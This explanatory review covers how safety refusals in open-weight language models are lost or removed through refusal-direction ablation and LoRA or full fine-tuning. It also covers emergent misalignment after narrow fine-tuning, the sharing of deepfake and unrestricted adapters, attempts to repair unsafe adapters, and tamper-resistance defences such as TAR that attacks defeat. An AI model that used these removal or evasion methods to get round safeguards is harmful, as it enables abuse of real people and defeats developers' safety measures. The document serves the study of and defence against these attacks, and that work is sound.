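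Wang and colleagues also found several directions that each worked about equally well alone. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues had found something similar in February 2026, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They studied 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to incomplete questions and to requests beyond the model's abilities, and each kind had its own direction. Strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the other groups.

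The July and October results are compatible, because the October study used small models that don't reason at length. Nobody has yet applied the October study's definition to a large reasoning model. The difference between the results matters less for open-weight safety than it might seem, because suppressing five directions instead of one takes a change of rank five, and ordinary LoRA adapters often have rank 32.

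### Why refusals are so concentrated

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the concentration to repetitive training examples. If nearly every example refusal starts with the same word, nearly every example pushes the activations the same way. Labunets measures this with the stable rank of a matrix, which uses the strengths of its rank-one pieces in the singular value decomposition:

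stable rank = (sum of the squared strengths) / (square of the largest strength)

The stable rank is 1 if a single piece makes up the whole matrix, and it equals the ordinary rank if all the pieces are equally strong. For a table of the first words in a set of refusals, it is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word. If 96% start with "I", the stable rank is 1.04. If the refusals are split equally among 16 first words, it is 16.

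The test case was OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer released versions from different stages of training. The base version hardly refused anything, and removing its supposed refusal direction had almost no effect. The model had a working direction after supervised fine-tuning, and removing it had a larger effect on versions from later stages. This would be expected if refusal training creates the direction, but the stages differ in too many ways to show which part of the training matters.

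Labunets then taught the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different words to open the refusals. Each run stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all versions started from a similar refusal rate. With more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and the model lost fewer refusals when one direction was missing.

Varying a model's refusals would take a developer almost no effort, but there is still little evidence that it helps. The evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters, and Labunets didn't test removing several directions or fine-tuning the refusals away. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on finding a single direction. Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

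### Losing refusals by accident

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, as happened when the clinic's model was trained on conversations between patients and doctors. Shallow safety training may explain this. In most harmless examples, a helpful answer immediately follows the request, so training on them makes a helpful opening more probable, perhaps for harmful requests as well. Qi, Panda and colleagues think this is probably part of the cause, but their word-by-word measurements of fine-tuning used harmful examples, so the evidence for harmless fine-tuning is less direct.

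Only some small changes undo refusals. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reviews work on a "safety basin", a region around the original weights within which random changes leave safety intact. Fine-tuning moves the weights out of this region. Winninger saw a similar contrast in activations. Removing up to ten random directions left refusals unchanged in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, though the smallest model's rate of harmful answers rose from 22% to 45%. Even training on harmless data can push a model in the particular directions that weaken its refusals.

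According to the same review, researchers found that locking the weights that matter most for safety and fine-tuning the rest didn't reliably preserve safety, presumably because training can weaken refusals through other weights. A clinic would do better to test the model's refusals again after fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that if the clinic publishes the weakened model or offers it as a service, people with harmful intentions can use it without having to modify it themselves.

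### Can one rank-one adapter make a model broadly worse?

A very small adapter can also cause a different problem, called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and others found this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws, after which the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the original rates of such answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment differs from losing refusals because the model gives harmful answers even when the questions are harmless.

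Turner and others (2025) showed that a single rank-one LoRA adapter is enough to make a model misaligned. Their training sets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Later researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B, where such an adapter for one weight matrix has fewer than 20,000 parameters. Turner and others also reported that the model went from aligned to misaligned within a short stretch of training.

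In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (July 2026) repeated the rank-one experiment with the financial advice and also ran a rank-32 version. They asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model score the answers for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. Training on the bad advice made the model misaligned. They then trained it on good advice, and about 40 examples seemed to remove the misalignment so thoroughly that another round of bad advice had little effect.

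This apparent cure was mostly an artefact of answer length. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. They also found no internal change that reliably coincided with the change in behaviour, which casts doubt on the sharp transition. Their own rank-one adapter did produce emergent misalignment, but they argue that its strength and permanence depend on superficial features of the training data. A separate test with harmful requests showed no strong effect, so a model can become misaligned in this sense and keep most of its refusals.

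Measured misalignment rates also depend on the test. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual method because its results change with the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. They tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. But models they fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the effect.

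It is unclear whether a smaller adapter makes the problem worse. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the flawed code and got 3.4% misaligned answers with a rank-32 LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They suggest that a LoRA has too little capacity to learn the narrow habit cleanly, so it strengthens a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the model already has. With openly bad medical advice, however, full fine-tuning also produced about 19% misaligned answers. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a model that handles both images and text, where misalignment rose steadily with the LoRA's rank.

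### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published a measurement of d90 for refusals, so the idea that refusals are easy to remove because they have a low intrinsic dimension is an inference. The inference is reasonable, because d90 tends to be small when a task only requires selecting something the model can already do, and a chat model can already both answer and refuse.

We can't infer d90 from the existence of a single refusal direction, because the two count different things. Writing down one direction in Llama-3 8B takes 4,096 numbers, and a random direction in the same space typically overlaps with it by only about 1/√4096, or 1/64. The d90 method trains along random directions, so it might need many of them to imitate one well-chosen direction. But many different changes to the weights may stop a refusal, which would lower d90.

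Researchers could safely measure how small a change undoes refusals by using a harmless subject. They would teach a model to refuse questions about gardening, the way developers teach real refusals, and freeze its weights as the starting point. They would then train it to answer those questions again, along a growing number of random directions, until it recovered 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives. The score would have to count correct answers, since a model that produces nonsense has also stopped refusing.

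The first model could be compared with a second, trained from the start on data without gardening. If refusals are a thin layer over intact knowledge, the first model should need far fewer numbers than the second. Running the test with both repetitive and varied refusals would also show whether Labunets' remedy makes refusals harder to train away, or only harder to remove along one direction.

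## What happens to safeguards when adapters are shared in the thousands?

When people share adapters, someone who can't train one can download it or use a website that runs it. The sites that host these files can make them harder to find, and one has deleted tens of thousands, but no site can recall the copies that people already have. Researchers can also repair some unsafe adapters, but this helps only if people choose to use the repaired version.

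### One upload, hundreds of downloads

The best figures are for adapters that teach an image model a real person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the public records of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, almost all for making realistic pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. Uploaders had tagged 80% of them as LoRAs, and many said they had used as few as 20 pictures for training.

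A fairly small group uploaded most of these models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded at least one, half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Download figures are a poor guide to harm, since one person can download many files and one file can produce any number of pictures. Tags are also a poor guide to sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid sexual tags. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag. In a smaller sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96% of about 2,080 models of real people depicted women.

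*It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) examined how such files reach less skilled people, using 165 days of posts on two forums between June and November 2025. On 4chan, where the more technical users gather, people shared 156 LoRA files that targeted 141 female celebrities. Reddit users shared links to 54 commercial apps that produce fake nude pictures. Experts on the forums taught newcomers, which helped the files and links spread.

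Many users never handle a file. Hugging Face, the main general-purpose site for sharing AI models, also hosts "Spaces", web pages that run a model for any visitor. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published an audit of Spaces, Bouchaud and Semenzin's *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). The researchers asked each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a person in a photograph, using AI-generated photographs to avoid harming anyone. Seven complied with a plain request. The researchers also used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video, and found that 3% checked their output for explicit material and none checked the user's request.

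The audit covered hosted tools, so it doesn't show how many of them depended on an adapter or had a safeguard removed. But it does show a limit of counting adapters. Bouchaud and Semenzin put up image-editing Spaces that returned only an error message, and logged 1,081 different requests in a week. About 61% of these sought to undress or sexualise a person in the picture, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. An editing tool needs just one photograph of anybody, whereas a face adapter needs a set of pictures of its subject, which favours celebrities.

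(The 61% is less certain than it looks. An AI model did the classifying, with manual checks on a subset, and users who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider their figures a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use.)

### How many language models have lost their refusals?

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. That is about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models on the site. The figure includes both adapters and full modified copies, and it counts uploads, so several may be versions of the same model. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) downloaded 14 public adapters from Hugging Face for testing, five of which were made to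 remove refusals.

Counting tags also misses models that lost their refusals by accident. Arazzi and colleagues put the number of LoRA adapters on public sites in the hundreds of thousands, most of which have nothing to do with safety. To test the effect of such adapters, they trained their own on material from eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. Models with these adapters gave harmful answers to 69.8% of harmful prompts. When the researchers added safety examples to the same training material, the rate was 1.4%.

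That comparison overstates how much safety an adapter removes. The researchers started from base models, which had never been trained to refuse requests, so most of the 69.8% reflects the absence of that training. When they trained adapters on models already trained to follow instructions, the figure was still 54%. Someone who downloads a legal or medical adapter gets no warning about the loss of safety, and the uploader may not know about it either.

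### After a host deletes a file

In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. Its rules had previously covered the pictures on display but not what a model could make, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest examples. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that the site then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media covered that research and later published *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

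Users had begun to organise an archive before the deletions started. 404 Media found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, under generic names that did not identify the people they depicted. A separate website listed whom each file depicted. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later reviewed the accounts of the most active uploaders and found that Hugging Face had not banned them. The company replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report it.

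This kind of archive is cheap to store because the files are small. Even at 100 megabytes each, a high estimate, 50,000 adapters take up 5 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. The same number of full image models at 5 gigabytes each would take up 250 terabytes.

Still, the deletions probably had some effect. The copies on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of what Civitai had removed, and people could no longer find them by searching for a celebrity's name. Other copies may have survived on private disks or other sites. But people now have to know that the archive exists, which deters casual users more than determined ones.

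Hugging Face could find many of the copies. Civitai identifies each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the hashes of deleted models. A host can automatically check new uploads against such a list, but this catches only exact copies, because changing any part of a file changes its hash. Testing what a model does is more robust. In August, AI Forensics added to its *Unmoderated by Design* page (2026) that it had built a prototype that automatically identifies Spaces capable of producing non-consensual intimate images. To test an adapter on its own this way, a host would first have to load it into the right model.

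A few hosting sites could restrict much of the supply of model variants used to make sexual AI video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of these videos to a small number of models, whose variants spread mostly through a few sites, including Civitai.

### Combining adapters and moving them between models

A user can add two LoRAs to the same model by adding both changes to each weight matrix:

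W' = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The rank of the combined change can be as high as the sum of the two adapters' ranks. BoostLoRA also merged its adapters this way, but it trained each new adapter on top of the previous ones. Two adapters from different uploaders have never been trained together, and each uploader could only have tested their own.

Merging could strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on whether the two changes reinforce or cancel each other. Arazzi and colleagues measured the overlap between such changes as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. Adapters from different fields overlapped little, with average cosines between about 0.03 and 0.14 across measurements. The researchers also calculated, for each field, the correction that would turn the unsafe adapter into its safely trained version. The average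 cosine between corrections for different fields was only 0.028.

So a safe legal adapter is unlikely to cancel whatever makes a medical adapter unsafe, and one all-purpose correction is unlikely to repair both. This is an inference from the weights, and cosine similarity doesn't capture how a model's layers interact. Combining changes can also wreck a model, as one repair in the clinical case did. A merged model therefore needs its own safety test, even if each adapter passed one separately.

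An adapter can also be loaded into any other model whose matrices have the same shapes, which usually includes fine-tuned versions of the original. If such a model has weights W + D, adding the adapter gives W + D + BA. When D is small, BA acts on nearly the same signals as before and should have a similar effect. When D is larger, it may not, and Arazzi and colleagues regard a LoRA as tied to the exact version of the model it was trained on. They ran the five refusal-removing adapters on versions other than those the adapters' makers had used, but these were base models with no refusals to remove, so the test can't show whether an adapter that removes refusals from one chat model would also remove them from another.

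### The hosts' rules and the law

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed to do any of these things. In early October 2026 the company took down a modified version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other unrestricted models from the same account stayed up, as did models that other uploaders advertised for the same purpose, and the company didn't explain the difference.

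Its policy on models of real people is open to interpretation. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a rule against publishing content without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and concluded that models of real people probably break it. 404 Media read the policy as prohibiting sexual content without consent, but found nothing that explicitly forbids a model of a real person.

After the AI Forensics audit, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes a small classifier that hosts can now use to score image-editing requests for the risk of non-consensual intimate imagery, though it protects only the services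 that choose to run it.

The European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), the ban also covers general-purpose systems that lack adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection.

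The ban goes further than a 2024 EU directive, which requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing such material. The ban covers generating the picture, even if it is never published. It is less clear how the ban applies to shared adapters, because an adapter can't generate anything until someone adds it to a model. A court may have to decide whether uploading one counts as supplying an AI system. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, had argued in July that a ban aimed at apps would miss the tools used to build them.

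In early December, one day after the EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect, nine of the ten most popular sites for making fake nudes were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

Other countries' laws focus on the images. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to make such an image of an adult, or ask someone else to make one, without that adult's consent. Civitai blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025, and Wagner and Cetinic cite a list that attributes this to another British law, the Online Safety Act.

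### Should hosts allow models without refusals?

People who test computer security need models that will discuss attacks, and ordinary refusals hinder their work. Safety researchers need such models too, as Dombrowski and colleagues needed them to measure the safety gap. Another argument for removing refusals is user freedom. The developer of one removal tool, who calls refusals "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply "an answering machine". According to an account of the same reporting, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), the developer also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, though he gives no figures.

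Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help defenders but objects to offering them to everyone. He told Stokel-Walker that criminals who are skilled enough could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing finished models on a mass scale is different. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release.

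The disagreement depends largely on who would do the harm. Removing refusals is easy for anyone with the skill, so a ready-made download helps a capable attacker very little. It helps someone without that skill much more, and the models they can download are improving. In a test by Anthropic in September 2026, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, a version of the model without its restrictions complied with every harmful request.

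Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction underlies many of these modified models, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like a middle ground between full developer control and almost no limits, so that users could adjust a model without removing every safeguard. Hosts already have one modest option of this kind, requiring users to accept conditions before downloading a file.

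The case for hosting adapters of real people is weaker. Some have a legitimate use, and 404 Media mentions two models of Vladimir Putin that people might use for satire. But a face adapter depicts a specific person, who can be asked for consent. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of that consent before accepting the file, so that they don't have to guess what each user intends. No such check exists for a language model without refusals, because its potential victims are unknown.

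### Repairing an unsafe adapter

A host or user who finds an unsafe adapter can try to repair it instead of deleting it. Arazzi and colleagues developed a way to do this without the adapter's original training data. They trained pairs of adapters on the same professional material, adding safety examples for one adapter in each pair. Then they trained small neural networks to turn the unsafe adapter's numbers into ones closer to the safe adapter's.

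One of these networks makes small corrections, which preserve the adapter's expertise but leave more harmful answers. Another makes large corrections, which reduce harm further but make every adapter behave like the same generic assistant. The method blends the two separately for each of the adapter's matrices:

repaired matrix = (1 − g) · small correction + g · large correction

Each term is the matrix as its network would rewrite it. A third network computes g, between 0 and 1, from simple statistics of the original matrix. The repair takes a single pass over the file.

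The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. The exact scoring differed between tests, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Adapters tested | Before repair | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The researchers' own, average over seven models | about 70 | about 13 |
| The researchers' own, on Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 21 |
| The researchers' own, on Qwen2.5-72B | 64 | 23 |
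| 14 public adapters | 49.2 | 34.9 |
| One adapter, with no attempt to resist repair | 82.5 | 2.5 |
| The same adapter, altered to resist repair | Not reported | 85.0 |

The drop from about 70% to 13% is impressive, and the repaired adapters lost only 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on factual questions. But these adapters were made the same way as the ones used to train the networks. On the public adapters, the repair removed less than a third of the harmful answers. Twelve of the 14 public adapters improved, one by 47 percentage points, while one got worse by 6. The two that didn't improve had many matrices that the networks couldn't process. The method also needs a new set of networks for every base model, so a host would have to prepare a set for each popular model on its site.

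Repair helps users who want the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a clinic that downloads a medical adapter. The clinic can repair the adapter itself, or the host can repair every upload and offer the repaired file. But a user who chose an adapter because it removes refusals can skip the repair, or get the original file from another site if the host has replaced it.

An uploader can also defeat the repair in advance, as the last row of the table shows. Arazzi and colleagues altered an adapter with full knowledge of the repair networks, and after repair it still answered 85.0% of harmful questions. The alteration moved the weights in nearly the opposite direction to a repair. The average cosine between the two directions was −0.78, compared with +0.53 for adapters retrained with safety examples. A host could look for this pattern if it had the unaltered adapter for comparison, but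 an uploader has no reason to supply one, and the researchers didn't build a detector.

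## Can a model be trained to keep its safeguards under fine-tuning?

Developers can train a model so that its safeguards survive some later fine-tuning, but no such defence has yet kept a model safe in a thorough independent test. Developers build these defences into the weights before release, so they don't need the user's cooperation, whereas repairing an unsafe adapter does. The best-known defence, TAR, can withstand hundreds of steps of some kinds of full fine-tuning. It does worse against LoRA adapters, it makes the model less capable, and people can sometimes get around it without training the model at all.

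### Rehearsing the attack during training

TAR (tampering attack resistance) puts simulated attacks into the developer's own training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it mainly to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from answering questions about dangerous subjects. An inner loop plays the attacker and an outer loop adjusts the defence:

1. Start with a model that has an ordinary safeguard. In this case, a first round of training pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards random values.
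2. Inner loop: copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how dangerous the copy has become at several points along the way.
4. Outer loop: throw the copy away and adjust the original weights slightly, so that the same attack would achieve less next time.
5. Repeat 750 times with a range of simulated attacks.

The outer loop looks for the weights θ that minimise

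λ₁ · [average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low if the attacked copy is still safe. L_retain is the original model's error on harmless text, plus a penalty for changing its activations on that text. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness. IMMA solves a similar nested problem for image models. Calculating exactly how θ affects the attacked copy would mean tracing the effect through every step of the attack, so TAR takes a shortcut and assumes that a small shift in θ shifts the attacked copy by the same amount.

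The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the attacked copy to spread probability as evenly as possible over all 128,256 tokens than by maximising the attacker's training error. When they maximised the error, the model learned to make it rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which it quickly fell again. With the even spread, the error never fell below 7 in one attack lasting 1,000 steps. An error of 7 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about one in 1,100.

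They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to the dangerous subjects. Guessing gets 25% of these questions right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. The last two columns give scores on general knowledge before any attack.

| Subject | No defence | Best earlier defence, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
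| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR did far better than the earlier defences, but general knowledge scores fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. A developer can preserve more general knowledge by accepting less protection. With a smaller λ₁, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and, after the attacks, 39.9% on dangerous questions.

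Honest users could still adapt the model. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on dangerous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when TAR defeats an attack, the attacked model also loses its general abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because it is the attacker's problem, but they note that an honest user whose training data happens to contain some of the forbidden material would also end up with a poor model.

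### Scrambling harmful content and making harmful training backfire

Two other defences change how the model represents harmful content internally. RepNoise, by Rosati and others (2024), trains the model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original claim that a protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Rosati and others acknowledged that more aggressive training could break the defence.

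Circuit breakers (Zou and others, 2024) train a model so that its activations on harmful content are at right angles to those of the original model. Later layers then don't get the signals they need to continue a harmful answer. This works very well against prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that fine-tuning removes this protection. The table gives the percentage of such prompts that succeeded before tampering and, on average, after five fine-tuning attacks, as well as a score out of 10 for conversation quality before tampering.

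| Defence | Before tampering | After tampering | Conversation quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7 | 72.5 | 8.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.4 | 84.8 | 8.0 |
| RepNoise | 18.8 | 74.5 | 6.2 |
| TAR | 31.4 | 63.9 | 6.3 |

The model with circuit breakers was the safest before tampering and the least safe afterwards, so a developer can't judge tamper resistance from an unaltered model's behaviour. TAR's advantage is much smaller here than it was for dangerous knowledge. The attacks still succeeded most of the time, and before any tampering the TAR model was twice as easy to trick as the ordinary one. RepNoise ran on an older Llama model, which makes its row harder to compare.

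A self-destructing model tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. SEAM, by Wang and others (2025), is a recent example, which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain and test. Its central loss is the cosine similarity between two gradients:

L_SD = cos(g_harmful, g_harmless)

One gradient is computed on harmful examples and the other on harmless examples. Each is the direction in which changing the weights raises the model's error on those examples fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their cosine is −1, and a training step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at harmless ones. SEAM combines this with one loss that moves the model away from harmful answers and another that keeps its refusals fluent.

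SEAM is meant to make a model destroy itself when fine-tuned on harmful data, but it guarantees little after the first few steps, because the gradients change as the weights move. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data, 73.4% of its answers to harmful requests counted as harmful, compared with 76.6% for the same model without SEAM. A model that had destroyed itself would have produced nonsense, which shouldn't count as harmful. They trained this SEAM model themselves, on different data from the original paper's, so the original version may do somewhat better.

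### How small changes to a test reversed its result

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the protected models that the developers had released. They first made a small change to the RepNoise test, shuffling training examples that had originally been presented in a fixed order, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training settings, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as one with no defence. When the researchers replaced the original paper's training code with a widely used standard program, the attacks succeeded more consistently.

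They found the same problem with TAR when they re-ran three attacks on the biosecurity model, five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the score back to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the score of the undefended model. Zhang's (2025) MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, similarly found that TAR made the model harder to tamper with than one without this defence, but that the same attack could succeed from one random starting point and fail from another.

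This kind of inconsistency favours the attacker, who can repeat the attack, check which run worked and keep that model.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the inconsistency to a software error. A standard library had overridden their random seeds, so their tests presented examples in orders already used in the model's defensive training. After they fixed this, TAR still withstood nearly all their attacks for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the outcome depended on the order of the examples. They had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps in an earlier version of their paper, but claim hundreds in the published version.

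A model's score also depends on how the questions are asked. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, about what guessing would give. Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o pick the answer out of the full reply. The score rose above 45% without any tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a lot of the forbidden material. The model they retrained on cleaner data no longer had this weakness, but it was overcautious about harmless biology questions.

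The most revealing test used no harmful examples at all. Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on ordinary biology texts, which TAR's designers had wanted it to remember, and its score on the dangerous questions largely came back. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour. A model can't learn dangerous biology from texts that don't contain it, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Both defences were supposed to remove harmful information, but they seem mostly to have hidden it. (Leaving the material out of pre-training is a different approach.)

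### A common test for 21 models

Until recently, each defence came with its own test, which made the results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless fine-tuning, to represent accidents, six used deliberate harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's activations. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, making 7,560 trials in all.

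A scoring model rated each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing it was. The researchers then kept the highest-scoring trial in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, the search can favour broken models. When the researchers searched only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's general score from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers would probably have been of little use.

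Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR and circuit breakers, and most of these did no better than the original. One of them, CRL, which builds on circuit breakers, may help prevent accidental loss of safeguards, because it lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. It did not change the average score after deliberate attacks.

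TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, more than any other defence, but it also reduced the model's general score from 0.45 to about 0.18 before any tampering. Some of that drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four, including the self-destructing defence SDD, changed the average harmfulness after deliberate attacks by at most 0.04 on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, nearly destroyed the Llama models' general abilities, and the attacks still worked. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. That is a smaller reduction than the one from the ordinary training that turns Qwen3-4B-Base into a chat model, which lowered the average from 0.84 to 0.76, though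 partly by making the answers to harmful requests worse.

These defences might have failed because their settings were wrong for these models. To check, the researchers tuned the settings of two defences, TAR and Booster, against a much weaker attack with few training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Tuning helped against that attack, lowering Booster's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 and TAR's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. But every version scored at least 0.82 against a full-strength LoRA attack.

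Larger models were no harder to tamper with. After harmful LoRA training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and neither large model had an added defence. Hossain says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that defences don't yet seem strong enough to guarantee that a public model will stay safe once others can modify it.

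### Does a defence against full fine-tuning stop a LoRA?

TAR gives the clearest evidence on whether a safeguard can withstand attacks that train few parameters, because it was developed using only attacks that trained every weight. When Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished biosecurity model with LoRA, its score returned to 68% and 62% in two versions of the attack, compared with 70.5% for a model with no defence. Measured from the 25% expected from guessing, these attacks restored 95% and 81% of the score TAR had suppressed. TAR did better on the other subjects, where LoRA restored 57% and 31% of the suppressed score in chemical security, and 51% and 42% in cybersecurity.

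LoRA succeeds against TAR where some full fine-tuning fails, even though full fine-tuning can reach any weights that a merged LoRA can. If TAR had removed every dangerous model near the released weights, it would stop both. It seems instead to block particular training paths to those models, and LoRA takes a different path. Some full fine-tuning does too: two full fine-tuning attacks with settings that weren't used in TAR's training brought the biosecurity score back to 60% and 61%. TAR's weakness against LoRA is therefore probably part of a broader weakness against fine-tuning it wasn't trained to resist.

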